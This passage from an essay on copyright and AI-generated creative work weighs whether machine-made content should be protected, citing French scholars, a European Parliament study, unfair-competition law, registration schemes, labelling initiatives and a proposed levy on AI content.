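The effect on human artists could be larger than the effect on investment. Deezer, a music streaming service, said in April 2026 that AI-generated tracks made up 44% of its new uploads, according to Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier. They also cite an Ipsos survey in which 97% of listeners could not tell a wholly AI-generated piece of music from a human one. Most of the uploaded AI tracks may never be played, but listeners who cannot tell the difference may accept the cheaper music.

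Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier report an argument by Noti-Victor and Tang, published in *The Atlantic* in April 2026, that leaving machine-made content unprotected gives companies a reason to keep hiring people. Suppose a games company can pay an illustrator £2,000 for a picture of its main character or generate one for £10. If it expects to sell T-shirts with the picture, stopping rivals from copying it may be worth £5,000, so the company hires the illustrator. If the law gave the generated picture the same protection, the company could save £1,990 and still stop rivals from copying it.

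This seems right for characters, hit songs and other works that companies expect to license. It does much less for the illustrator who used to draw leaflets for the local dentist, because the dentist doesn't care whether another dentist copies the leaflet. Companies can also generate a picture, pay someone £100 to rework it and rely on copyright in the changes.

Whether losing this protection for human jobs would be harmful depends on what copyright is for. *The Economics of Copyright and AI*, C. Peukert's December 2025 study for the European Parliament, treats consumer welfare as the main test of policy and finds that consumers receive most of AI's benefits. It recommends a compulsory licence, under which developers could train their systems on any work for a fee set by a regulator. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier, who quote the study, object that this approach treats authors as content suppliers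 and creation as a way to meet demand.

The study is mainly about training, but both standards can be applied to the £10 novel. A new right fails the consumer standard because readers would pay more for a book they would have had anyway. It also fails the French authors' standard because it would remove one of the few commercial reasons to prefer a human novelist. Only someone who cared much more about the publisher's profits than about readers or writers would support it in that case.

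### Smaller remedies

Unfair competition law might help the publisher with the £15,000 marketing bill. French courts can stop parasitism, which means profiting from another business's efforts and reputation. The claimant has to identify a specific economic value and show that the defendant intended to benefit from it. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier expect this to help very rarely with machine-made content, because something anybody can easily generate has little individual value. A proven bestseller looks like an exception, since its sales records would show its value. The publisher would have to sue each time, but nobody would acquire a right in the 990 novels that stayed on the hard disk.

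Registration would also eliminate most unwanted rights. Communia wants to require it for full copyright in all works, which would be difficult because the Berne Convention forbids making authors' rights depend on formalities. That objection is much weaker against Shtefan's scheme for content with no author. If registering a picture cost £20 and took ten minutes, people would register the few they hoped to sell and leave the rest free for anyone to use.

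Labels can help buyers without giving anyone an exclusive right. On 10 July 2026 a coalition of music organisations announced a voluntary scheme for labelling recordings as "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". The labels don't determine whether a recording has copyright, but listeners who prefer music made by people can use them when choosing what to hear. VG Wort, a German society that collects royalties for writers, has gone further since 2023 by requiring authors to confirm that the works they register contain no AI-generated text.

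The French inquiry also considered a charge on machine-made content that would leave everyone free to use it. Victor Hugo proposed a similar fee in 1878, to be paid by publishers who used works in the public domain. In the modern version, anyone who showed or played wholly AI-generated content in public would pay a flat fee into a fund for human creation. The fee would apply even to a leaflet for a free event, because it is meant to make human work relatively more attractive.

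Some French venues already refuse to pay the usual royalties on recorded music, saying that they play only synthetic tracks. A levy on machine-made content would remove part of that saving. But Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier doubt that it would work at present, since users don't have to disclose that a machine made the content. A levy would also give venues a reason to claim that a person wrote their music.
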